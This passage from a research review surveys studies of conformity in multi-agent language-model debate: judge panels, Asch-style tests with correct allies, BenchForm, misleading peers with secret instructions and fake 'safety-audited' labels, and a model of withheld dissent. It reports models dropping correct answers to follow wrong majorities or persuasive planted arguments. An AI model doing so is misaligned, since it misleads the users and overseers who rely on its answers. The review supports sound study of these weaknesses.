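Those eight changes came from two programs, each with four majority votes to replace. The check therefore went from correcting two programs to correcting none. Before any programs dropped out, 98 of the 600 had a 4-to-3 split, and the majority was right on 65.3% of these, compared with 85.5% of the rest. Giving the check one vote raised accuracy on the 98 by 5.8 points on average, but the confidence interval included zero.

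A developer who can run tests would probably not give them one vote in seven. Letting the test result overrule the panel prevents the judges from outvoting it, but the developer has to decide when to trust an incomplete set of tests over seven judges. Shu tried overruling only narrow majorities. This raised accuracy by 0.69 points before the debate but could not be used afterwards, because no narrow majorities were left. Overruling the panel whenever the test disagreed lowered accuracy by 0.34 points after the debate. It is safer to run the check on the first, independent verdicts.

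### The programs that dropped out

More than half of the 600 programs are missing from the main results. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's response lacked a readable verdict, which left 323 programs after the first debate round and 291 after the third. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the first 277 removals.

The programs lost in the first round were more often closely contested. Of these, 31.1% had started with a 4-to-3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The initial majority was correct on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others. Comparing the same 291 programs across rounds avoids a false trend, but it cannot show how debate affects the hardest cases, where a dissenter would be most valuable.

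The pattern was much the same with Doubao removed from the panel, as unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. That analysis also covers only about half of the programs (298). In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

### Changed answers without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, also had models answer a second time without peers, but they tracked individual answers instead of unanimity. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under each of three conditions: without peers, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning.

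Copies changed 37.0% of their answers without seeing their peers' answers, 46.9% when they saw those answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Counting every change after a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overstate how often copies conform.

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the copy kept its answer when asked to reconsider alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the copy had kept its answer alone. Even this stricter count probably includes some random changes. On another set of questions, three identical requests to the same model gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, so keeping an answer once does not prove that it was stable.

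Of the 960 switches, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 were from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 were from one wrong answer to another. The study's definition of conformity covers all of these, though some were probably sensible updates.

Seeing reasoning did not clearly make the changes of answer more accurate. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when shown only the other answers but changed it once it saw the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. In a separate test, on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer and 87.0% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation.

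Discussion did not make the final votes more accurate. On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 42.2% of the time after a second look alone and 45.9% after seeing its peers' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. With the peers' reasoning, the majority was right on 107 questions that it got wrong after a second look alone, and wrong on another 107 that it had gotten right. The discussion also used 57% more text than the second look.

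Hao and colleagues then tried to suppress harmful conformity. They predicted which copies were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and encouraged those copies to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points in that group, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. The predictor identified copies that were likely to switch, but it could not be used to identify which copies were right.

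### What a model that gives in still represents

A model that adopts the majority's answer may still represent the facts behind its old one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for such facts inside four open models, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. Scripted peers then all answered Rome, and neither Spain nor Italy was mentioned in the conversation.

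Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to read the model's internal activity as it began its second answer. The lens translates activity in the middle of a network into the words the model is poised to produce. They measured how often the original middle step, such as a country, ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 word fragments, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. A score near 1 means the middle step was almost always in the top 100, and a score near 0 means it appeared there no more often than the unrelated name.

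Among models that had given in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 39%, Gemma 25% and Llama 90%.

These scores could have come from the model reading its own earlier answer, which was still in the prompt. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, models that gave in still represented the original middle step, with scores from 0.25 to 0.43. Hiding it also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89% and lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 71%. The measured rate of conformity therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt includes the model's earlier answer.

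"Dissent" is a strong word for this finding, because a model may represent Spain whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, whatever it takes the final answer to be. Ni and Zou say the measurement shows that a model represents a premise, not that it holds a belief. The models that adopted their peers' answer also represented the middle step behind that answer more often than an unrelated step.

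Changing the models' internal activity gives somewhat stronger evidence. Adding the signal for the original middle step to Qwen3.5-4B brought back the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated signal. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their confidence intervals meet. The method had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. At least in the smaller Qwen model, the original middle step could still lead to the original answer after the model had stopped giving that answer.

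A low score also does not show that a model has changed its mind. When a coordinator told models to report a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the original middle step nearly disappeared in three of the four models, presumably because a model that has been told what to say does not need to work out the question. Internal readings are also not an easy way to improve a vote. In the first round of unscripted debates, voting on them was less accurate than voting on the stated answers in all four models.

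Models can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile, but in over 90% of comparisons their final choice matched their first. These questions have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the models were right to keep their choices, but it does show that models do not always converge.

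### Do peers mislead more than they correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the two effects directly. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six invented peers and then answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same wrong one.

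When all the peers were wrong, models that started with the right answer abandoned it 62.9% of the time, up 47 percentage points from 15.6% in the baseline. When all the peers were right, models that started with a wrong answer corrected it 51.5% of the time, up 19 points from 32.7% in the baseline.

Comparing the two rises exaggerates the asymmetry. In the baseline, the right answer already has three votes and each wrong answer has one, which protects models that start out right and helps those that start out wrong. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer than the rises. According to Qu and colleagues, the gap also exists because the peers gave no reasons that could help a confused model, and because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

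The models behind this average also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, whether that meant abandoning a right answer (95.5% of cases) or correcting a wrong one (98.2%). Gemma 2 9B rarely changed its answer, abandoning 18.4% of its right answers and correcting only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

Hao and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry with GPT-4o. When at least one peer had the right answer, copies that started wrong adopted it 33.1% of the time, while copies that started right switched to a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. These rates are adjusted for how many peers supported the copy's own answer. The peers in this study were real copies of the model and often disagreed with one another, whereas Qu and colleagues made the peers unanimous in their main comparison.

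The balance in a real group also depends on which answers the peers hold. Among GPT-4o copies that started out wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, so being more open to their peers' answers could not have corrected them.

### Conformity in frontier models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one about the "____" destruction of the rainforest, to measure which words it preferred and how strongly. They then offered the model pairs of words, alongside two fillers, and told it that a group of other participants had all chosen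 the word it had picked less often on its own.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show a small change in preference that a single answer would miss. When the model often produced both words on its own, one other participant raised the share of answers matching the group by 22 points, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

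The models moved less towards words they had never produced themselves. A group of ten participants shifted a model's answers by 30 points towards a word close in meaning to the model's favourite and by 24 points towards a less similar one. The average shift towards a word with a very different meaning was zero. Influence grew with group size up to five participants but changed little between five and ten.

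This pattern could result from sensible updating. Several words can fit a blank equally well, and a model with almost no preference among them loses little by taking the one others chose. A shift of 49 points in such a case is weak evidence of whether the model would give up a correct diagnosis or accept a faulty program. The experiment covered only ten sentences, and none had a single right answer.

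It does suggest that frontier models are most open to influence on questions where they already have doubts. In a group debate, a split vote would also be most informative on those questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might lead a model to an answer far from its own through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

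## Whether one correct ally helps a model resist a wrong majority

Qu and colleagues found that small models often abandon right answers when all their peers agree on a wrong one. A single correct ally might help them resist, as it helped people in Asch's experiments.

### One ally in Asch's experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch invited people to what he told them was a test of visual perception. Each participant sat with seven to nine others who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a target line. The right answer was easy to see, but on some trials all the others gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Soffer and colleagues recount that participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

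Asch's ally confirmed what the participant saw and also broke the group's unanimity. Experimenters can separate these effects by using a dissenter who gives a different wrong answer, which breaks the unanimity without supporting the participant. In 1969, Vernon Allen and John Levine extended Asch's method from lines to questions of fact and opinion. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Allen and Levine found extra dissent reduced conformity on factual questions but had less effect on opinions. Perhaps any disagreement about a fact shows that the group can be wrong, while someone with an unpopular opinion needs another person who shares it.

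Models may not react to an ally as people do. A person who contradicts a whole room risks embarrassment, but a model answering a single question has no reputation to protect, and an ally is just another line of text in its prompt. If the model simply counted answers, replacing one of seven wrong peers with an ally would still leave the wrong answer well ahead, by five votes instead of seven.

### The direct test on language models

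Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. The nine multiple-choice tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's test, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs.

Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right were used in the experiment. The model then saw each of these questions again in a fresh prompt, below the answers of seven invented participants, given as letters without reasons. Either all seven gave the same wrong answer, or six did and the fourth participant gave the correct one. Conformity was the share of trials in which the model switched to the majority's wrong answer.

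On average, models conformed in 13.3% of trials without an ally and 14.1% with one. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 1.4-point fall to a 3.0-point rise. An ally as helpful as Asch's would have reduced conformity to about 2.3%, so the experiment rules out an average effect anywhere near that size.

The effect varied with model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with an ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Five of the eight smaller models conformed more, and Qwen2.5-7B had the largest rise, at 9.6 points. The evidence that an ally helps larger models is weak, because if the ally had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, all four would still conform less one time in sixteen.

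The comparison with people is also imperfect. Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8% of trials without an ally, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 10.8%, so in most models there was less conformity for an ally to remove. The line test was also hard for the smallest models, those with up to 4 billion parameters, which chose the right line only 48% of the time when alone, compared with 33% expected from guessing. So some of the right answers they later abandoned were probably lucky guesses, whereas Asch's participants could plainly see which line matched.

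### More than one ally

Soffer and colleagues also replaced more of the seven wrong peers with allies. The table shows average conformity on the eight tasks where they tested every number of allies.

| Parameters | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion (2 models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion (6 models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
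| 27 billion or more (4 models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

One ally reduced the larger models' conformity by about 15%. It took three allies among seven peers to reduce their conformity by a proportion similar to what one ally achieved with Asch's participants.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that the small and medium models abandoned the wrong answer only once it was outnumbered. This is roughly right, but conformity in both groups had already fallen by more than 40% when the model had three allies and the wrong answer still led by four votes to three. These models seem to respond to how close the vote is as well as to which side is ahead. Either way, one ally among seven peers leaves the vote too lopsided to help them.

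### Step-by-step reasoning

The models in these tests had to answer with only a letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning, conformity to a unanimous wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, a far larger drop than an ally produced.

Adding one ally to the reasoning prompt lowered average conformity from 6.7% to 6.0%, which was not a statistically significant change. No model's conformity rose by more than 1.2 points, so the harm to smaller models largely disappeared. In the larger models, conformity fell from 2.6% to 1.2%, a drop of more than half but only about one trial in 70.

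Reasoning also made the smallest models less sensitive to the number of allies. When they reasoned, their conformity fell gradually from 14.3% with no ally to 9.9% with four and 5.5% with five. With four allies, most peers were right, yet the models followed the wrong minority more often when they reasoned (9.9%) than when they did not (3.5%). Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct consensus. Reasoning may make models more independent without making them much better at telling which peers are right.

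### Allies with group labels

People conform more to their own group. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong majority belonged to the participant's group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another group.

Soffer and colleagues tested whether labels affect models in the same way. They told each model which group it was in and labelled each peer. One version used meaningless Blue and Green groups, another separated AI systems from people, and a third separated the model's own family from GPT models. The table shows average conformity across the three versions. Without labels, conformity was 13.3% for direct answers and 6.7% with reasoning.

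| Wrong majority | Prompt | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's group | Direct answer | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | Direct answer | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Model's group | With reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group | With reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When models answered directly, an ally with the same label as the majority made almost no difference. A correct outsider made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group, while a correct member of their own group made them less likely to follow a wrong majority made up of outsiders. Perhaps an ally whose label differs from the majority's draws attention to the division between the groups, which strengthens whatever effect the labels already had.

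The labels also had a larger effect than the ally. Without an ally, conformity was 9.1 points lower when the majority came from the other group. None of the allies changed average conformity by more than 4.6 points.

Soffer and colleagues report that once models reasoned, none of the allies reduced conformity to the model's own group, but their baseline was a majority without labels. Compared with the same labelled majority and no ally, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 8.1% to 7.1%. Against a majority of outsiders, such an ally lowered it from 5.6% to 3.9% (p = 0.0001). This second result is the study's clearest statistical evidence that one correct ally can help, though the benefit is less than two percentage points.

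The version with AI and human labels is relevant to human oversight. Models that answered directly followed a wrong AI majority in 17.4% of trials without a human ally, and in 20.0% when one human participant gave the right answer. When models reasoned before answering, the human ally reduced the rate from 8.1% to 6.9%. Both changes are small and would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so they do not establish that models disregard human dissent.

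The effects were larger when labels suggested trustworthiness by describing some participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited. When the model and the wrong majority both had such a credential, models conformed in 23.5% of trials. Adding a correct ally without the credential raised this to 35.8%. An ally with the credential lowered it to 20.6%, but not significantly. The credential was a single unverified statement in the prompt, so whoever writes the labels can cause a correct ally to increase conformity. Removing labels unrelated to the evidence would avoid this problem.

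### BenchForm's unreliable dissenter

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a test with 3,299 multiple-choice questions and six scripted peers. In one setting, Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of the six dissented. The design of that setting makes it a poor test of an ally, although the result seems to show more clearly than the previous experiment that a dissenter can increase conformity.

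BenchForm's simplest test of a wrong majority resembles Asch's. All six peers give the same wrong answer to one question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.3% alone to 56.8% in this setting, and Qwen2-7B's fell from 52.9% to 2.8%. The main tests of dissent used two longer settings, in which the model first sees a record of five earlier questions:

- In the Trust setting, the peers were right on the earlier questions and give a wrong answer to the current one.
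- In the Doubt setting, the peers were wrong on the earlier questions and give the right answer to the current one.

Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate in the misleading settings as the share of questions the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in that setting. In the Doubt setting, a high rate therefore means the model rejected a correct group. Llama3-70B's rate of 69.9% there indicates distrust rather than conformity in the usual sense.

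Weng and colleagues added a dissenter to the Trust setting by reversing one peer's answers throughout, so that this peer was wrong on every earlier question and right on the current one. With this dissenter, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9%, and Llama3.1-405B's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%.

In a sample prompt, the dissenter, Jack, has a record of contradicting the five other peers and the model's own scripted answers, and he is wrong each time. The model therefore has good reason to ignore him when he later gives a correct answer. Ignoring him would not by itself explain the rise, but the model may have treated his support for an answer as evidence against it. The test therefore shows the effect of an ally with a bad record, which Asch's ally did not have.

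The dissenter in the Doubt setting, by contrast, was right on the earlier questions, but it now gives a wrong answer while the other five peers give the right one, so it isn't an ally either. Some of the large improvements in the study also involve more than one dissenter. For example, GPT-4o's conformity rate in the Trust setting fell from 37.9% to 17.3% when three of the six peers dissented, which split the peers evenly.

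Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority on single questions, with no earlier history that could discredit anyone. Changing the size made little difference to Llama3-70B but a substantial one to Qwen2-72B. Llama3-70B had less room to improve, since a unanimous wrong majority overturned only 14.7% of its right answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B.

### Prompts that encourage independence

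Weng and colleagues tried two remedies that do not need an ally. In one, they changed the standing instructions to describe the model as a "thoughtful and independent thinker" that checks others' answers but may agree with them. In the other, they asked the model to re-evaluate its answer.

They measured independence as the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model also answered correctly in both the Trust and Doubt settings.

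| Model | Original independence | With the independent persona | With re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | Little change |

Re-evaluation greatly helped three of these models, but it raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate in the Trust setting from 30.5% to 45.0%. When re-evaluating, Qwen2-72B tended to discard its own answer and adopt the majority's. The other models' gains may also come partly from having a second attempt, and not only from resisting peers. Shu and Hao and colleagues both found that models change many answers on a second look even when they see no peers.

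The persona made Llama3.1-405B less likely to accept correct answers from its peers. When the model got a question wrong alone and then saw six peers give the correct answer, it switched to that answer 29.0% of the time without the persona and 13.2% with it. BenchForm counts this drop as a success because it reflects less conformity, but a user who wants correct answers loses more than half of the useful corrections. A higher independence score is therefore not enough to show that a prompt improves a group's decisions.

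### A dissenter with a different wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues tested whether breaking unanimity is enough to help a model resist a wrong majority. They added a peer that gave a different wrong answer, so no peer supported the right one. They called this peer a devil's advocate, but its answer was scripted rather than generated by a model told to disagree.

The experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the factual tests included only questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. The dissenter clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. It had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with. Unlike Allen and Levine's participants, Llama 3 responded about as strongly to dissent on opinion questions as on factual ones.

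A related test used trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B repeated the user's error 25.2% of the time. When the prompt also contained a different wrong answer, that rate fell to 12.4%, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 87.6%. The model hardly ever replaced one wrong answer with the other. The second wrong suggestion seems to have weakened the influence of the first and let the model use what it had already learned.

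Oddly, a wrong dissenter helped these models, although a correct ally did not help models of similar size in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. Repetition may be part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 attended heavily to the repeated answers in the prompt. Replacing the list of answers with one sentence saying that every participant had chosen the same answer also reduced conformity substantially. If models conform partly because an answer is repeated, any different answer might weaken the effect.

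But a correct ally also breaks the repetition, so this cannot be the whole explanation. In the newer experiment, the ally's answer always came fourth and was followed by three more wrong answers, which may have restored the majority's influence. The experiments also used different models and prompts. A fair comparison would test the same models with a correct ally and with a wrong dissenter in the same position.

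Other studies of correct allies also conflict. Soffer and colleagues describe *Conformity and social impact on AI agents*, a 2026 study by Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and David Garcia that gave models visual tasks like Asch's. A small share of correct peers was enough to reduce conformity, and an even split nearly eliminated it. But in a 2025 study by Xuan Liu and colleagues, one correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested on multiple-choice questions. Perhaps an ally helps more when the model can check the answer against an image, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

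Bellina and colleagues also found that larger models conformed less on simple visual tasks but were as vulnerable as smaller ones on tasks near the limit of their ability. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that models were more likely to conform when they were less confident in their original answer. Across 57 exam subjects, Llama 3 conformed more in those where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78). A model probably needs an ally most when it is unsure of an answer, but that is also when it is least able to tell that the ally is right.

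### Allies who give reasons

The peers in most of these tests gave only an answer, but a real ally could explain why the majority is wrong. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) let peers give reasons. The study used questions with verifiable answers because much of the earlier work, including a 2025 study of group conformity by Min Choi and colleagues, had dealt with opinions and open-ended debates.

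One model made the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers, all copies of the same model. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. Replacing one of five misleading peers with an honest one gives an approximate measure of how much an ally helps.

The table shows accuracy on science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test.

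| Deciding model | Alone | No honest peer | 1 honest peer | 2 honest peers | 3 honest peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 19.5% | 29.3% | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 15.2% | 23.3% | 36.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.2% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 40.8% |

Adding one honest peer restored about 36% of the lost accuracy for GPT-4o, 21% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 15% for Qwen2.5 14B. It also raised the accuracy of all six models on every set of exam questions and every set of questions about social stereotypes. The models returned to roughly the accuracy they had when answering alone only when honest peers formed a majority.

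These gains may understate the value of a correct ally, because an honest peer could be wrong. GPT-4o answered fewer than half of these science questions correctly on its own, so its honest copy often supported a wrong answer.

But something other than its reasons may have made the ally more useful. The prompt told the deciding model to combine everyone's views into one conclusion, which encouraged it to rely on its peers. With five misleading peers, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 1% on all four sets of exam questions, so even a weak source of correct information could help. The ally was also one of five peers instead of one of seven. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experiment would have to remove them while keeping the same peers and answers.

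Ko and colleagues also found that a peer's ability and the length of its argument can affect a model's accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate when stronger models wrote the misleading arguments, while Qwen2.5 14B resisted such arguments better when weaker models wrote them. A single misleading peer among five had more influence when it wrote more. On questions whose text contained enough information to answer them, Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points of accuracy when that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs.

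A single peer can therefore influence a model, but in these tests the stronger or longer argument was always wrong. In one transcript, Qwen2.5 7B followed one misleading answer from a stronger model even though four other peers gave the right answer. A capable ally with a detailed argument might help a correct model in the same way, but letting all dissenters write longer arguments would also help those that are wrong.

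### Untested models and prompts

Tests of a single correct ally mostly leave out current frontier models. The largest model in Soffer and colleagues' experiment had 72 billion parameters. BenchForm included Llama3.1-405B, but its dissenter in the Trust setting had a bad record. The closed models used by Ko and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are from 2024. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested recent frontier models, but every participant in their invented groups chose the same word, so there was no ally.

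Those models were most easily influenced where they were already uncertain. If the same is true of factual questions, models will rarely conform to a wrong majority on easy ones, so an ally will make little difference there. A useful test would focus on questions that a model usually, but not always, answers correctly.

Several setups also need testing. Soffer and colleagues asked ordinary models to explain their answers, but models trained to reason at length may behave differently. Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model acting as the decision-maker was similarly vulnerable to misleading peers, but this does not show how much one correct ally would help it. The experiment with unlabelled allies left out explanations, other speaking positions and further rounds of discussion, in which an ally could answer objections or give in to the majority.

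Any such test would also have to prevent models from recognising Asch's experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models shown a unanimous wrong majority almost never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. Naming it made no difference to two Llama models but made gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model, conform. When the prompt also gave gpt-oss-120B an agreeable personality, it conformed in 96.7% of trials. A model that can reproduce Asch's result when the prompt names the experiment might also reproduce his well-known finding that an ally reduces conformity, even if a correct peer would not help it in ordinary use.

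## What happens to a correct model that is outnumbered

An ally helps a model keep its correct answer. If the group decides by vote, a lone correct model has to keep its answer throughout the discussion and persuade other models to adopt it.

### Logic puzzles with known answers

Wu and colleagues tested this on puzzles about characters with hidden roles. A knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies, and a spy may do either. The characters make statements about one another, and the solver has to work out every role. The roles follow logically from the statements, so a lone model with the right answer has an argument that ought to convince the others.

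Three models first assigned all the roles independently. They then debated the characters one at a time and could revise their assignments after each exchange. A final vote settled each role. Wu and colleagues recorded each model's position before a round and whether the model was right afterwards.

Models that began in a correct majority were still right more than 97% of the time. Among models that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6% in one of its teams. These lower figures indicate a correct dissenter's chances, because it has to persuade members of the wrong majority. *Minority Sentinel* cites the 3.6% as evidence that models abandon correct judgements, but that figure measures how often a weak model left a wrong majority.

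If the correct dissenter holds firm and the other two models decide independently, the vote comes out right when at least one of them switches to the right answer. This happens 57% of the time if each has a 34.4% chance of switching, and 7% of the time if each has a 3.6% chance. These figures are rough because the measured rates may include rounds in which all three models were wrong, with no correct dissenter to follow.

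Models in the minority ended up right more often when they had started right than when they had started wrong. This differs from Carro and colleagues' panels of identical judges, where being right gave a minority judge no protection. But a tendency to keep the initial answer, right or wrong, could by itself explain why models that started right did better. A model that keeps its answer 60% of the time ends up right in 60% of the cases where it started right and in at most 40% of those where it started wrong.

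### Strong and weak teammates

The strength of the models mattered more than the rules of the debate. A team of three different strong models did best, slightly ahead of three copies of one strong model. Three copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did badly under every debate arrangement. Showing the models each other's confidence, letting them choose the order of discussion and adding a second pass made no significant difference.

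A strong model can be right and still have trouble persuading weaker teammates. On puzzles with eight characters, models that received good arguments from GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the good arguments came from GPT-4.1 mini. This is probably because the strongest model on a team has only weaker models to persuade, while the other models' teammates include the strongest one.

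On four-character puzzles in this study, the average model's accuracy rose from 35.3% before the debate to 77.1% after it, and the group's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. A puzzle counts as solved only when every role is right, so a group can start below its average member if weaker models outvote a strong one on even a single role. A correct minority can contribute a lot to such a group. However, the models also reworked the puzzle after every character, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much the models would have improved by reworking it alone.

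Groups that began with no clear majority got about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right by the end, after adjustment for initial accuracy and other factors. Perhaps models examine the arguments more closely when there is no majority to join. Starting a strong model in the minority had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it reduced agreement.

Wu and colleagues also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade the reasons the debaters gave for agreeing or disagreeing. Debaters that followed highly rated reasons were right over 90% of the time, and most of the others less than 55%. This is weaker evidence of rational persuasion than it seems, because the grader had the puzzle's solution and its highest grade required the debater to behave correctly, so good grades and right answers were bound to go together.

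### How 2-to-1 splits end

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They followed groups of three copies of the same model that had split 2 to 1 on their first answers. When a group became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. The lone model's answer won in at most 17–27% of these cases, and probably fewer, because some groups may have settled on a third answer.

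Few dissenters remained after a longer discussion. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the models reconsidered alone. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* describes an earlier study by Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu, who found the same tendency and called it a "tyranny of the majority".

Most of these switches to the majority answer were probably justified, since the majority is usually right. Batra and colleagues found that accuracy after three rounds of debate was about one percentage point higher than in the initial vote for two of their models, with no clear change for the third. But for all three models, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when the models reconsidered alone.

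The dissenter's argument seems to matter. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B only a peer's reasoning, its preference moved more than twice as far towards the peer's answer as when they showed it only the answer. A lone model therefore has some influence beyond its vote, though a persuasive wrong argument has that influence too.

### A mathematical account of withheld dissent

A correct dissenter cannot persuade anyone if it withholds its answer. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much withholding a correct minority can withstand. Their account has two main quantities: p, the accuracy of a member answering alone, which is also the share of a large group that starts out right, and the withholding rate c, the probability that a member who privately disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's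 answer.

There are two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and every member has a private answer and a public one. In each round, a member sees the public answers of q others:

1. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer.
2. If most of them differ, it states the majority's answer with probability c. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a.
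3. A member that states its own answer may then reconsider, with a probability of ρ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it. If it reconsiders, it ends up right with probability r.

Let Z be the share of members who are privately right and Y the share who are publicly right. The public share in the next round is

Y(next) = (1 − c) × Z + c × M(Y)

where M(Y) is the chance that most of the q visible answers are right. With three visible answers, M(Y) = 3Y² − 2Y³. If 10% of the group publicly gives the right answer, a member sees a correct majority only 2.8% of the time, so a small minority almost never looks like a majority to anyone.

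When nearly everyone is wrong, the private share changes by

Z(next) = [1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ] × Z, with γ = ρ × (2r − 1)

The term c × a is the loss from members who give in and come to hold the majority's answer. The term (1 − c) × γ is the net gain from dissent that members state openly. The correct minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

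### A worked case

If a = 0.5, ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and q = 3, then γ = 1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.6 and c* = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Suppose 20 of a group's 1,000 members are right.

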